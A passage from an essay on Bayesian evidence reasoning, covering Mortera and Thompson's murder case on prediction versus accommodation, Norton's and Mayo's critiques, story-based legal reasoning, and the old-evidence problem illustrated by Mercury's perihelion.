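| And that he did not know the DNA result when he spoke | 36% |
| Or, instead, that he did know it | over 90% |

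The last two rows differ only in whether the defendant knew the DNA result. He is probably innocent if he did not know it and very probably guilty if he did.

### A simplified calculation

Mortera and Thompson do not print every table in the network, so the calculation below simplifies theirs, but it shows where the large difference comes from. It keeps their odds of 37.6 to 1, their 1% chance that the killer was Samoan if the defendant is innocent, and the probabilities in the table for his claim. It also assumes that the unknown blood is certain to have a Samoan type of profile if the killer was Samoan, and has a 1% chance of one otherwise.

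In a hypothetical group of 38,600 men in the defendant's position, 37,600 are guilty and 1,000 are innocent. None of them knows the DNA result. Ten of the innocent men saw a Samoan killer and say so. Of the guilty men, 5%, or 1,880, invent a Samoan killer. The claim alone therefore favors guilt by a ratio of 5 to 1, because 5% of the guilty men make it, compared with 1% of the innocent men.

If we count only the men for whom the unknown blood has a Samoan type of profile, all ten of the innocent men who made the claim remain, but only about 19 (1%) of the guilty ones. The probability of guilt is then 19/29, or about 65%. The liars could not have known which story the blood would support, so the DNA result shows that nearly all of them lied.

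If every man knows the DNA result before he speaks, the test no longer does this. For 376 guilty men, the blood has a Samoan type of profile, and all of them say the killer was Samoan. The ten innocent men who saw a Samoan say the same. About ten other innocent men saw someone else, but the blood in their cases happens to have such a profile, and half of them also say the killer was Samoan. So about 391 men make the claim, and 376 of them, or 96%, are guilty.

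| Evidence added to the original four | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, made without knowing the DNA result | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 99% |
| DNA result only | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Both, and he did not know the result | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Both, and he knew the result | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 96% |

The DNA result alone helps the defendant little, because a Samoan killer was so improbable to begin with. The defendant's claim alone hurts him. Together they help him a great deal, but only if he made the claim without knowing the result. If he knew it, adding his claim to the DNA evidence slightly raises the probability of guilt, from 95% to 96%.

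These percentages depend heavily on how rare the DNA profile is. The ratio of about 300 in Mortera and Thompson's case suggests that the chance of such a profile without a Samoan killer should be nearer 0.3% than 1%. With 0.3%, the same calculation gives 36% and 91%, which match their figures.

The figures also depend on how likely a liar is to pick this story. If a guilty man who did not know the result had a 1% chance of blaming a Samoan, the 65% in the table would fall to 27%. If the chance were 20%, perhaps because Samoan gangs had been in the news, the 65% would rise to 88%. Here, a prediction is risky to the extent that a liar would have been unlikely to guess it, and the riskier the defendant's story is, the more it helps him.

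The most doubtful assumption is that a Samoan killer must have left the unknown blood. A man who stabs someone may not bleed, and a stain in a public park could be from somebody else. If there were a 50% chance that the killer had left it, the probability of guilt for the defendant who knew nothing of the DNA result would be about 79%. His prediction would still help him, but his chance of innocence would no longer be close to even.

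### When nobody is sure what he knew

If a court doesn't know whether the defendant had heard about the DNA result, the fit between his story and the result is evidence that he had. In the simplified calculation, a 50% prior chance that he knew rises to 93% after the claim and the DNA result, because a liar who knows the result is far more likely to tell a story that fits it than one who doesn't. The claim is a collider, like the perfect list of coin tosses in the network for Maher's argument.

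Even a small chance that the defendant knew the result counts heavily against him. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that he knew it, the probability of guilt is 84%, compared with 65% if he certainly did not. An innocent defendant therefore has good reason to put his account on record, with a date, before anyone analyses the blood.

This creates a problem for the right to silence. A man who saw a Samoan killer but followed his lawyer's advice to say nothing until the prosecution had disclosed its evidence would appear 96% likely to be guilty, even though his story was true. Mortera and Thompson's network also treats his silence with the police as evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Leaving out that silence would reduce the probability of guilt from 65% to 39% for a defendant who spoke without knowing the DNA result. A legal system may decide to ignore this evidence to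 protect the right to silence, but its reason would be fairness rather than an error in the calculation.

Police can control part of what a suspect knows by choosing when to reveal their evidence. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* reviews research which suggests that revealing too much early in an interview can help deceptive suspects lie convincingly. Interviewers can more easily draw out statements that contradict the evidence if they first ask suspects to account for it without revealing it, or if they reveal it gradually. *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* likewise reports that earlier research found more such contradictions among guilty suspects when interviewers revealed the evidence late. In the network, withholding the DNA result makes it certain that the suspect did not know it, so the result cannot have influenced his story.

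The date of the laboratory's report is only a rough guide to what the defendant knew. Suppose the laboratory finished its work on Monday, and the defendant described the killer on Tuesday from a cell where nobody could have told him the result. His claim is as valuable as if he had made it before the result. Or suppose he killed the dealer beside a patch of blood that he had seen a Samoan man leave there that afternoon. He could then blame a Samoan long before anyone tested the blood, and the match would be no surprise. The node in the network represents whether he knew the DNA report, but it should represent whether he knew anything that would let him anticipate it.

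Mortera and Thompson are right that a defendant who spoke first could not have shaped his story to fit the DNA result. But a defence consultant who has heard the story knows which result would help. If this led the consultant to wrongly report a Samoan type of profile 2% of the time, the probability of guilt would be 85%, not 65%. The risk is probably smaller than this for DNA frequencies, because another expert can check the calculation. Keeping the story from the consultant would remove the risk.

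### From the trial to science

Mortera and Thompson expect the order of theory and evidence to matter mainly when the evidence may have been shaped to fit the theory, or the theory inappropriately shaped to fit the evidence. Otherwise they expect it to make no difference. For example, whether the defendant was running from the park does not depend on when his lawyer thought of a third man.

The murder case illustrates both circumstances at once. The defendant's claim is evidence, because a witness's statement bears on what happened, and it is also the source of the defence's theory. If he knows the DNA result, he can shape both the evidence and the theory with a single sentence. In science, the two circumstances usually occur separately. The observer effects and fraud discussed in the previous section shape evidence to fit a theory, and overfitting and fudging shape a theory to fit evidence.

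Mortera and Thompson's main scientific example is an imaginary health study that finds a link between eating kumquats and good digestion. They would be sceptical if the researchers had searched their data for anything interesting, or had planned to test fruit in general and switched to kumquats when the results for fruit were disappointing. They would be much less sceptical if the researchers had independent grounds for the theory and ran the study to test it. They argue that Bayesian networks can represent such effects, but do not build one for this example.

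Such a network may not resemble the one for the murder. If the researchers publish their results for every food, the likelihood ratio for the link is the same whether they thought of kumquats before or after looking. Independent grounds for the theory would raise only its prior, as in Keynes's diagnosis, and representing that does not require a node for what the researchers knew.

Readers need such a node when they have to rely on what the researchers chose to tell them. If they publish only the link with kumquats, as the historian published only a field with shells, readers need to know how many foods the researchers examined and whether they already knew the results when they chose kumquats. Their article is then like the defendant's claim, because they might have produced something equally convincing even if the theory were false. Mortera and Thompson's two circumstances are a sensible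 guide to where to look for this problem, but their murder case cannot show how common or how large it is in science.

### Whether this refutes the view that timing is irrelevant

Mortera and Thompson present their result as contradicting philosophers who hold that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it came before or after the theory. They argue that the order can change how probable the evidence is under each theory, and so how strongly it supports a theory. But they share their opponents' main assumption, that support depends only on those probabilities.

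Once the network includes what the defendant knew, the order has no further effect. Given the killer's identity, the DNA result and whether the defendant knew it, the date of his claim does not change the probability that he would have made it. Someone who thinks timing is irrelevant in itself can accept every number in the network, but would insist on describing the evidence fully, as "he said the killer was Samoan, without knowing the DNA result". The same words from a man who knew the result would be different evidence, which is why the ratio differs.

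Howson and Franklin, who argued that timing is irrelevant, had already reasoned in this way about Maher's coin tosses. In the passage that Hudson quotes, they accept that a correct list is no evidence of reliable information if the subject was told the results first. They take account of what she had been told but give no weight to dates.

The order in which the evaluator learns the evidence, by contrast, does not affect the final probability. In the simplified calculation, suppose two jurors both know that the defendant was unaware of the DNA result when he spoke. One hears about his claim first, which multiplies the odds of guilt by 5, and then about the DNA result, which divides them by 100. The other hears about the DNA result first, which divides the odds by about 2, and then about the claim, which divides them by about 10. Both jurors end with one twentieth of their original odds, and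 a 65% probability of guilt. The claim raised the odds for the first juror and lowered them for the second because only the second already knew the DNA result.

The case also doesn't support a general preference for new evidence. As Mortera and Thompson point out, the defendant's claim is the old evidence and the DNA result the new evidence if he speaks first, and the labels are reversed if the DNA result comes first. Of the two, the claim's value changes most directly with what he knew. The unknown blood fits a Samoan killer equally well in either order, but the claim is valuable independent evidence if he speaks first and nearly worthless if the DNA result comes first.

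The murder case does count against judging the defendant's story only by how well it fits the DNA, without asking how he came to tell it. But Keynes and Howson did not hold that view about witnesses. Their examples were theories that readers could examine for themselves, such as the laws of dynamics or a hypothesis about an urn. A jury cannot examine what the defendant saw in the park, so it has only his word, and the value of that depends on what he would have said if he had seen something else.

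## The view that Bayesian networks are the wrong tool

The disputes so far have mostly been about what to put into a Bayesian network, but other critics object to using one at all. The philosopher John Norton denies that probability is the right measure of all evidence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks how well a theory has been tested, which she thinks is a different question from how probable it is. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that courts should compare explanations of the evidence rather than use it to calculate probabilities.

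### Norton on local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that facts about a particular subject are what justify an inference from evidence. Peden illustrates this with gases and birds in a review of the same title. Physicists can infer from a few samples that all samples of a gas obey Boyle's law, because of what they know about gases. Inferring the colour of a whole species of bird from a few specimens has the same form but is riskier, as the discovery of black swans showed.

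Norton concludes that no single set of rules for weighing evidence applies everywhere, because any such rules must assume something about the world beyond logical consistency, and that assumption could be false somewhere. He accepts Bayesian calculations where known facts supply the probabilities, as in games of chance and radioactive decay.

Norton's best-known examples concern ignorance. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton (2009) borrows one from Glenn Shafer, who asked how probable it is that there is life near the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing might give life a low probability, but they must then give "no life" a high one, as if they had good reason to believe there is none. Giving each a probability of 1/2 looks neutral, but this only works when there are two possibilities.

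Norton shows why with an example from Keynes:

1. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. We have no reason to favour any of the three, so we should support them equally. If support is a probability, each gets 1/3.
2. Ireland and Great Britain together are the British Isles. We also have no reason to favour France over the British Isles, so each of these gets 1/2.
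3. France now has a probability of both 1/3 and 1/2, which is impossible.
4. Suppose we insist on equal support under both descriptions. If France has the value x, then so do Ireland, Great Britain and "Ireland or Great Britain". But the probabilities of claims that exclude each other add up, so x = x + x. Then x must be 0, and the three countries cannot add up to 1.

Most people blame the rule that we should support possibilities equally when we cannot tell them apart, but Norton keeps that rule and gives up adding probabilities. In his alternative, a claim that must be true has the value 1, an impossible claim has 0, and every other claim has the same value, which represents ignorance.

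This doesn't trouble many Bayesians, because they regard a prior as a personal opinion, which doesn't have to represent ignorance. Others use a range of priors. If the historian puts the prior for her harbour between 5% and 20%, the shells, with their likelihood ratio of 18, raise it to between 49% and 82%. Using a range helps only if she knows enough to narrow it. If she allows every prior from 0% to 100%, the posterior can also be anything from 0% to 100%, however many shells she finds.

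Norton's argument therefore seems right about complete ignorance, but few investigators are completely ignorant. If 100 of 1,000 similar sites were harbours, that is the kind of local fact he asks for. In the park murder, the 1% share of Pacific Islanders is a fact about the city, but the 30% chance that an innocent witness would stay silent is only Mortera and Thompson's judgement.

Norton also objects that the posterior depends entirely on probabilities that someone assigns before finding F, and that a determined person can choose them to get any answer. The shells and the anchor together have a likelihood ratio of 324, but someone who began with a prior of one in a million would still give the harbour a probability of 0.03%. Bayesians reply that opinions converge as evidence accumulates, but Norton points out that they may still be far apart at any given time. This is another reason to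 report the likelihood ratio separately from the prior.

That does not help when the ratio is 1. In the late nineteenth century, experimenters failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. One hypothesis is that there is no ether. Another is that the ether exists, but the Earth happened to be at rest in it during every experiment. Both imply the result, so the first can end up more probable only if its prior was higher. Norton finds it odd that Bayesians must penalise the second hypothesis in advance, by just the right amount. But the penalty need not involve foresight. As with the river's ten silting rates, the Earth could have had many speeds through the ether, and being at rest every time is only one of the possibilities.

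In a different reply, *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) questions whether local facts can settle such disputes. It argues that the main disagreements between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of induction. The disagreement between Bayesians and Mayo fits this description well.

### Mayo on severe tests

Within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in New York, nineteen callers claimed responsibility. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, notes that the claims had little credibility because the bombing was already on the news. But the investigators also built their theory from known evidence. An identification number on a piece of the wrecked truck led them to the man who had rented it. Anyone could have made a call, but the number would be very unlikely to have led to that man if someone else had rented the truck.

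Mayo calls this difference severity. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) counts a finding as good evidence for a theory only if it fits the theory and the method used would probably not have produced so good a fit if the theory were false. On this view, it does not matter in itself whether anyone used the finding to build the theory.

Mayo's simplest example is an average test score. Three students score 1,000, 1,100 and 1,500, and their teacher adds up the scores, divides by three and claims that the average is 1,200. Giere, who held that a finding cannot support a theory built to fit it, argued that such a fit is certain "no matter what". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo replied that this phrase can mean either that the claim would fit whatever the scores were or that it would fit whether it was true or false. Only the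 first applies to the teacher's claim, because correct arithmetic would have given a different number if the average had not been 1,200. The claim has therefore passed the most severe test possible.

If researchers search through data by testing 20 unrelated factors, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A correlation found this way fits the data, but the search would probably have produced one even if none of the factors mattered.

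Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. In the case of the average, she asks whether this particular claim would have fitted the data if it were false, but in the case of the search, she asks how often the method would have produced some false claim that fits. Mayo replied that both express a single idea. The objection matters because someone has to decide which method produced a finding, and different descriptions of the method can give different severities.

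### The eclipse plates

Mayo's historical example is the test of general relativity during the 1919 solar eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice as much as Newton's theory predicted. British astronomers photographed the stars from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Principe, off West Africa. Two sets of photographic plates supported Einstein. A third, from one of the telescopes at Sobral, seemed to contradict him, and the astronomers set it aside because they believed the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror.

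This looks like an ad hoc rescue, since they used the plates to argue that the plates were unreliable. Mayo defends them because the claim about the mirror had passed a severe test. The question is whether they would have found the same fault if the result had suited Einstein. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* recounts that the astronomers at Sobral noticed the blurred images when they developed the first plates. They could see the blurring without knowing how far the starlight had bent.

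Hudson has questioned whether the historical evidence justified rejecting the plates. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, thinks the expedition leaders had reasonable grounds for rejecting them, and that a 1979 reanalysis of the plates appears to vindicate their decision. Mayo points out that even reliable plates would have severely tested only one part of general relativity, because the theory could be right about starlight and wrong about something else.

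### Severity and the likelihood ratio

A severe test and a high likelihood ratio both require that the finding be improbable if the theory is false. Severe testing and Bayesian analysis sometimes give the same numbers. *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) considers a sample of water temperatures with an average of 151 degrees and a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is at most 152 has a severity of 0.84, because if the true average were exactly 152, a sample average above 151 would occur 84% of the time. The severity is 0.97 for the claim that it is at most 153, and about 0.3 for the claim that it is at most 150.5. A Bayesian who initially considered all temperatures equally probable would give the three claims almost the same probabilities as these severities.

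The approaches differ on whether results that could have occurred but did not should count. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, a fair coin would give at least nine heads 7.3% of the time. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would give at least nine heads only 3.3% of the time. The plan therefore changes the severity of the test. But the likelihood ratio in favour of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair coin is 4.8 under either plan, because it depends only on the tosses that took place.

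For Mayo, this is a serious flaw in the likelihood ratio. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin will eventually get a sequence that looks significantly biased by the usual 5% standard, provided they can wait long enough. Bayesians reply that it is much harder to mislead a person who has a definite prior. Norton cites a result by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. If a hypothesis is false, the chance of ever raising its probability from p to q by continuing to collect data is at most

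p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

Raising a false hypothesis from 10% to 90%, for example, has at most a 1.2% chance of success.

This is a good reply when readers can see all the data. When they can't, Mayo is right that they need to know how the investigators worked. But a network can include this information, as in the example of the historian who dug in ten fields and published only one success.

The approaches also differ over priors, which severity does not use. Digging for shells is a fairly severe test of the harbour theory, yet a historian whose prior for a harbour was 1% would still think one improbable after finding shells. Mayo does not claim that a well-tested theory must be probable, but a historian deciding whether to pay for a full excavation needs to know how probable the harbour is as well as how severely the theory has been tested.

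### Comparing whole stories

Allen and Pardo hold that jurors do, and should, ask which side's explanation better accounts for the evidence as a whole, rather than multiply probabilities. On their view, jurors in a criminal trial should convict only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and none in which he is innocent. Mackor, Jellema and van Koppen defend similar approaches in the Netherlands.

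Their most practical objection is that nobody knows many of the probabilities a network needs. In the murder case, Mortera and Thompson put the probability that the resident would see nobody else near the park if there was a third man at 0.1. A value of 0.3 seems no less reasonable, but in the simplified calculation it would lower the probability of guilt for a defendant who did not know the DNA result from 65% to 39%.

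Allen and Pardo add that even good statistics may not supply the right number. Pacific Islanders made up 1% of the city's population, but their share of the people in that park at night might have been 5%. Changing only this figure lowers the 65% to 27%. Both shares could be correct, and probability theory does not determine which group to use.

Claims with several parts also cause a problem. Suppose someone suing for damages must prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the injury. If each part has a probability of 70%, independently of the other, the probability of both is only 49%. A court that applied "more probable than not" to the whole claim would reject it, although each part meets that standard on its own. If the court compared single stories instead, the claimant would win, because no other combination has a probability above 21%, even though the three combinations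 in which the defendant should win add up to 51%. Allen and Pardo allow a party to put forward several explanations together, which brings their method closer to the probabilistic one.

The best defence of networks is that people who compare stories still rely on probabilities without stating them. A juror who finds a Samoan killer far-fetched has some idea of how common such a killer would be, but nobody can question a figure that the juror never gives. Stories can also mislead, because extra detail can make a story better but less probable. Norton recalls Kahneman and Tversky's experiment in which people read a description of a woman called Linda and judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

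Stories do seem better for working out what might have happened, since the husband at Simonshaven supplied a possibility that no calculation would have produced. A network is more useful for checking whether two pieces of evidence are independent, as with the eyewitness and the fingerprint examiner. Where its numbers are guesses, the reader should see how much the answer changes when they do. (How to choose and test them is discussed later.)

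### Rivals nobody has thought of

All of these criticisms arise because P(F | not-T) is an average over every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. Norton gives the example of Einstein's 1905 proposal that the simultaneity of distant events depends on the observer's motion. Most physicists had never considered this, so they had no prior for new evidence to change.

The harbour example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the historian reserves part of her prior for an unknown explanation of the shells and reduces the priors of the harbour and the known alternatives in proportion. The probability of the shells is still 0.9 if there was a harbour and 0.05 under the known alternatives. The table gives the posterior for the harbour.

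| Probability of shells under the unknown explanation | No prior reserved | 10% reserved | 30% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 47% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 38% | 17% |

With 30% reserved for an unknown explanation, for example, the harbour has a prior of 0.07 and the known alternatives share 0.63. If that explanation makes the shells as probable as a harbour does, the posterior for the harbour is 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.0315 + 0.27), or 17%. But nobody can calculate the share to reserve or the probability of shells under an explanation nobody has described.

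Bayesians can reply that a network compares rival explanations that have already been listed. In every cell of the table, the harbour is twice as probable as the known alternatives combined. The historian can therefore report a 67% probability for the harbour if the truth is among the explanations she has listed. Coming up with new explanations is a separate task, because no theory of evidence can generate them.

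This reply is sound, but it makes the answer more modest. In the bottom right cell, the harbour has a probability of 17%, the known alternatives 9% and the unknown explanation 74%, so a historian who chose the harbour over the known alternatives would be right to prefer it but would probably still be wrong about the field.

People who reject networks still face the problem that the true explanation may not be among those they have considered. Mayo requires that "the theory is false" cover every way it could be false, which is why she thinks the eclipse tested only the claim about starlight. Jurors who choose the best available story may have only false ones to choose from. According to Peden, Norton thinks scientists reach the best explanation by eliminating its rivals, and accepts that their list of rivals is always incomplete.

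If the historian reserves some probability for explanations she has not considered, she can at least notice when her list of theories may be incomplete. Suppose she reserves 10% and then makes a discovery that has a probability of only 0.1% under the harbour theory and each of its known rivals. If an unknown explanation would give the discovery a probability of even 10%, the probability that the truth is something she has not considered rises from 10% to 92%. Both 10% figures are guesses, but a finding that every listed theory makes very improbable is a good reason to look for another theory.

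How much to reserve depends on how well people have explored the subject. Archaeologists know most of the ways shells get into fields, whereas physicists in 1900 had little idea what might replace Newton's theory. (Whether a failed search for alternatives supports a theory is discussed later.) Jellema has argued that a criminal court should not convict if it has good reason to believe there are plausible explanations nobody has thought of. It might have such a reason if the police stopped looking for other suspects on the night of the arrest.

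## Whether findings known before a theory can support it

Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Newton's theory could not fully account for Mercury's orbit. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity could, and physicists have treated the orbit as strong evidence for his theory ever since. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in his 1980 essay "Why I am Not a Bayesian" that Bayes' theorem cannot explain why the orbit counts as evidence for the theory.

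Glymour's argument is short:

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(T | F) = P(T) × P(F | T) / P(F).
2. Everyone already knows F, so P(F) = 1.
3. If F is certain, it is certain whether or not T is true, so P(F | T) = 1 as well.
4. Therefore P(T | F) = P(T), and F gives T no support.

In the odds form, if F is already known, P(F | T) and P(F | not-T) are both 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so F does not support T. Glymour thought this conclusion was plainly false, because Copernicus had argued from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established.

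If the argument holds, only new findings can support a theory in a network. The historian's shells would multiply the odds of a harbour by 18 if she dug them up today, but would leave the odds unchanged if she had known about them since childhood. Even the null support thesis is less strict, because it rules out support only from findings that someone used to build the theory.

The argument raises two questions, which philosophers call the static and dynamic problems of old evidence. The static problem is why Mercury's orbit supports general relativity today, when people have long known about both. The dynamic problem is why physicists became more confident in the theory in 1915, when they had learned nothing new about Mercury. An answer to one may not answer the other.

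### Setting the finding aside

Howson originally replied that we should use the probabilities we would have if we did not know F. A historian who has always known about the shells would ask how probable they would seem without that knowledge. With the usual numbers, that probability is 0.135, and the shells raise the probability of a harbour from 10% to 67%, as before.

It is hard to say what those probabilities would be. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) recounts that Mercury's odd motion led astronomers to search for an unseen planet, Vulcan, and led Simon Newcomb to suggest a small change to Newton's law of gravity. If nobody had known about the motion, these ideas might never have occurred to anyone. A physicist who tries to reason as if the motion were unknown must decide whether to set these ideas aside too. A historian who thought of the harbour only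 because of the shells has a worse problem, since without the shells she would have had no opinion about a harbour.

In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), Howson gave up this reply. He still thought that some findings are too entangled with the rest of our knowledge to remove, but his main objection was that the reply is incoherent for anyone who takes probabilities to be personal degrees of belief. Such a person is certain of F, so they must give it a probability of 1. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of their error. Someone certain of F expects a penalty of 0 for stating 1 and 0.25 for stating 0.5, so stating 0.5 would misreport what they believe.

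### Learning that the theory explains the finding

In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that confidence in general relativity rose because of the discovery that it implies Mercury's orbit. The statement that a theory T implies a finding F can have a probability below 1 until someone works it out, even if F itself is certain.

Being unsure whether a theory T implies a finding F conflicts with a rule of probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Garber avoided the conflict by treating "T implies F" as a statement with no internal structure. Howson called this "selective blindness". He also thought it bizarre that a purely mathematical fact should confirm a theory of gravity, when nearly all physicists, including Einstein, thought that Mercury's orbit had confirmed it.

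Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson offered a more general version in 2015. They replaced implication with explanation and considered whether the theory adequately explains F and whether its best rival does. They assumed that

- T is more probable if only T explains F than if neither does;
- T is more probable if only T explains F than if only the rival does;
- T is more probable if both explain F than if only the rival does;
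- T is at least as probable if both explain F as if neither does.

If all four combinations are possible, learning that T explains F must raise the probability of T, whatever the probability of F. The invented numbers below meet the conditions.

| What explains the finding | Chance of this beforehand | Probability of the theory in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the theory | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 30% |
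| Neither | 50% | 20% |
| Only the rival | 30% | 5% |

The theory starts with a probability of 19.5%, the average of the last column weighted by the chances. Learning that the theory explains the finding leaves only the top two rows and raises its probability to 40%. Learning that the rival doesn't explain the finding then raises the theory's probability to 50%.

The proof is sound, but its conditions come close to assuming the result, since they require a theory to be more probable when it explains F. They also leave open how much more probable, which a likelihood ratio would measure. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but considers newer versions, including this one, unsound or insufficiently motivated. Eva and Hartmann (2019) write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that no solution is considered definitive. They propose that a theory gains support when we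 become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we know, which would mean moving towards the top row of the table.

A network can show how a finding and an explanation together affect the probability of a theory. Suppose the historian has always known about the shells but is unsure whether a harbour on this coast would have left any. She thinks the probability that such a harbour leaves shells is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05, where 0.05 is also the probability for any other field. Let X be the claim that the probability is 0.9. Arrows run from T and X to F, which makes F a collider.

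Given the shells, the probability of a harbour is 51%. When a geologist then shows that X is true, the probability rises to 67%. If nobody had known about the shells, the geologist's result would have left the probability at 10%. So the shells are evidence for the harbour, and the historian learns from the geologist's result how strong that evidence is.

This example also answers an objection by Pregel (2023) to a solution by the philosopher Jan Sprenger, which combines Garber's approach with Howson's original reply. Pregel argues that removing F from scientists' beliefs cannot explain how an insight raised their confidence while they knew F. In the example, the historian knows about the shells throughout. But X is a claim about harbours, which can have any probability. Einstein's result was a calculation, and the ordinary rules of probability describe someone who already knows the answer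 to every calculation. Howson replied that deductive logic makes the same idealisation and nobody objects. That is true, but the rules of probability still don't explain the rise in confidence in 1915.

### Supposing the theory true

A better reply to the static problem is to question the third step of Glymour's argument. In work on conditional degrees of belief, Sprenger interprets probabilities in Bayesian inference as suppositions made within a model, so P(F | T) is how probable F would be if T were true. Someone who has watched a coin land heads ten times in a row is certain that it did, but can still say that a fair coin would do so with probability 1/1,024.

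Howson (2017) reached a similar position by a different route. He took P(F | T) to depend only on what T and some stated background information imply, so learning F cannot change it. He credited this reply to Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* (1983) and concluded that treating probabilities as purely personal beliefs cannot solve the problem.

Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, blames the problem on careless notation. If B is everything we know except F, then Glymour's P(F) = 1 is really P(F | F, B) = 1, which is trivially true. Bayes' theorem uses P(F | B), which is usually less than 1. According to Jefferys, Glymour proved only that we cannot use the same evidence twice.

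Jefferys supports this with a story about a friend, Tom, who knows nothing about Mercury. Tom hears about the two theories, chooses the same priors as Glymour and works out what he would conclude from either result. Glymour then tells him about Mercury's orbit. Tom becomes more confident in general relativity, while Glymour's own calculation leaves his confidence unchanged. The two men started from the same priors and now have the same information, but they disagree.

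This seems right about the likelihoods, but the priors are harder. Jefferys acknowledges that one must choose them without taking F into account and that this "might pose some problems of its own", but leaves those problems aside as unrelated to Glymour's argument. Howson's original reply faced the same problems. The historian can avoid them if she knows that 100 of 1,000 similar sites were harbours, but there are no such figures for theories of gravity. Howson's answer was that the prior need not be exact if the likelihood ratio is large enough. If the ratio is 10,000, priors of 1% and 50% both give posteriors above 99%.

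### Whether there was ever a problem

Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes Sprenger and Hartmann, who call the problem "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" to Bayesian accounts of science. But Mortera and Thompson write that "there was never an actual problem". They say that Glymour considered one hypothesis when he should have compared at least two, and that he overlooked the subjunctive meaning of P(F | T), which is how likely F would be if T were true.

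In their first example, we know that John won a lottery but can still say that he would have been very unlikely to win if the lottery was fair. Their second example is a medical test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test detects 99% of cases and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Even after a patient tests positive, the probability of a positive result calculated from these figures is still 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. The probability that the patient has the disease is about 17%.

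The arithmetic is correct, but both examples rely on the suppositional reading, which is itself one of the disputed solutions, so they cannot show that there was no problem to solve. Without that reading, comparing two hypotheses does not help either, because if being certain of F makes P(F | T) equal to 1, it also makes the probability of F equal to 1 given not-T or any rival theory.

The medical example also makes the suppositional reading look easier than it often is. The 99%, the 5% and the 1% come from studies of other patients, so nobody is tempted to change them when one more patient tests positive. But in the Mercury case, someone has to decide what we would have expected under the rivals to general relativity.

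### Calculating the support from Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, advances slightly with each orbit, by 5,599 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jefferys and Berger attribute 5,025 of these to a slow drift in the astronomers' frame of reference and 531 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 43 or so.

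Jefferys and Berger calculate how an observer in the early 1920s should have weighed this discrepancy. They take their data from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0. He gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

A measurement can take any value in a range, so the calculation compares probability densities, which are the heights of the two theories' probability curves at the observed value. Einstein's curve is centred on 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so its height at the observed value of 41.6 is about 0.16.

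The rival is a "fudged" version of Newton's theory, with a quantity that astronomers could adjust to fit the observations, such as the mass of Vulcan, the amount of matter in a ring around the Sun, a slight flattening of the Sun or Newcomb's change to the law of gravity. Jefferys and Berger centre this theory's curve on zero because Newton's theory had worked well elsewhere. They give it a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds because an effect as large as 100 would also have noticeably disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars. After allowing for measurement error, the curve's height at 41.6 is about 0.0056. Dividing the unrounded heights gives a likelihood ratio of 28.6 in favour of Einstein.

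The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so they also tried every other value.

| What the adjustable theory predicts | Ratio in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|
| A normal curve around zero, standard deviation 50 | 28.6 |
| A normal curve around zero, with the standard deviation that suits it best | 27.8 |
| Any symmetrical curve that falls away from zero | at least 15 |

Using a minimum ratio is a good way to handle old evidence, because nobody has to reconstruct exactly what astronomers would have expected if they had never measured Mercury's orbit. Jefferys and Berger say that one must set the rival's predictions without looking at the data, but everyone in the 1920s had already seen them.

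The minimum still depends on symmetry, which Jefferys and Berger defend only for rivals that could equally well have slowed the perihelion's motion. If a rival could only have speeded it up, all its probability would lie on one side of zero. This would double its density at 41.6 and halve the ratios, to about 14 for the first row and 7.5 for the last, which would still favour Einstein.

Mortera and Thompson cite the result as odds of about 30 to 1 for general relativity over Newton's theory. But the figure is a likelihood ratio, so it equals the odds only for someone who initially thought the two theories equally probable. Someone who gave general relativity a prior of 10% against the adjustable theory should end with a probability of 76%, and someone who gave it 1% should end with only 22%.

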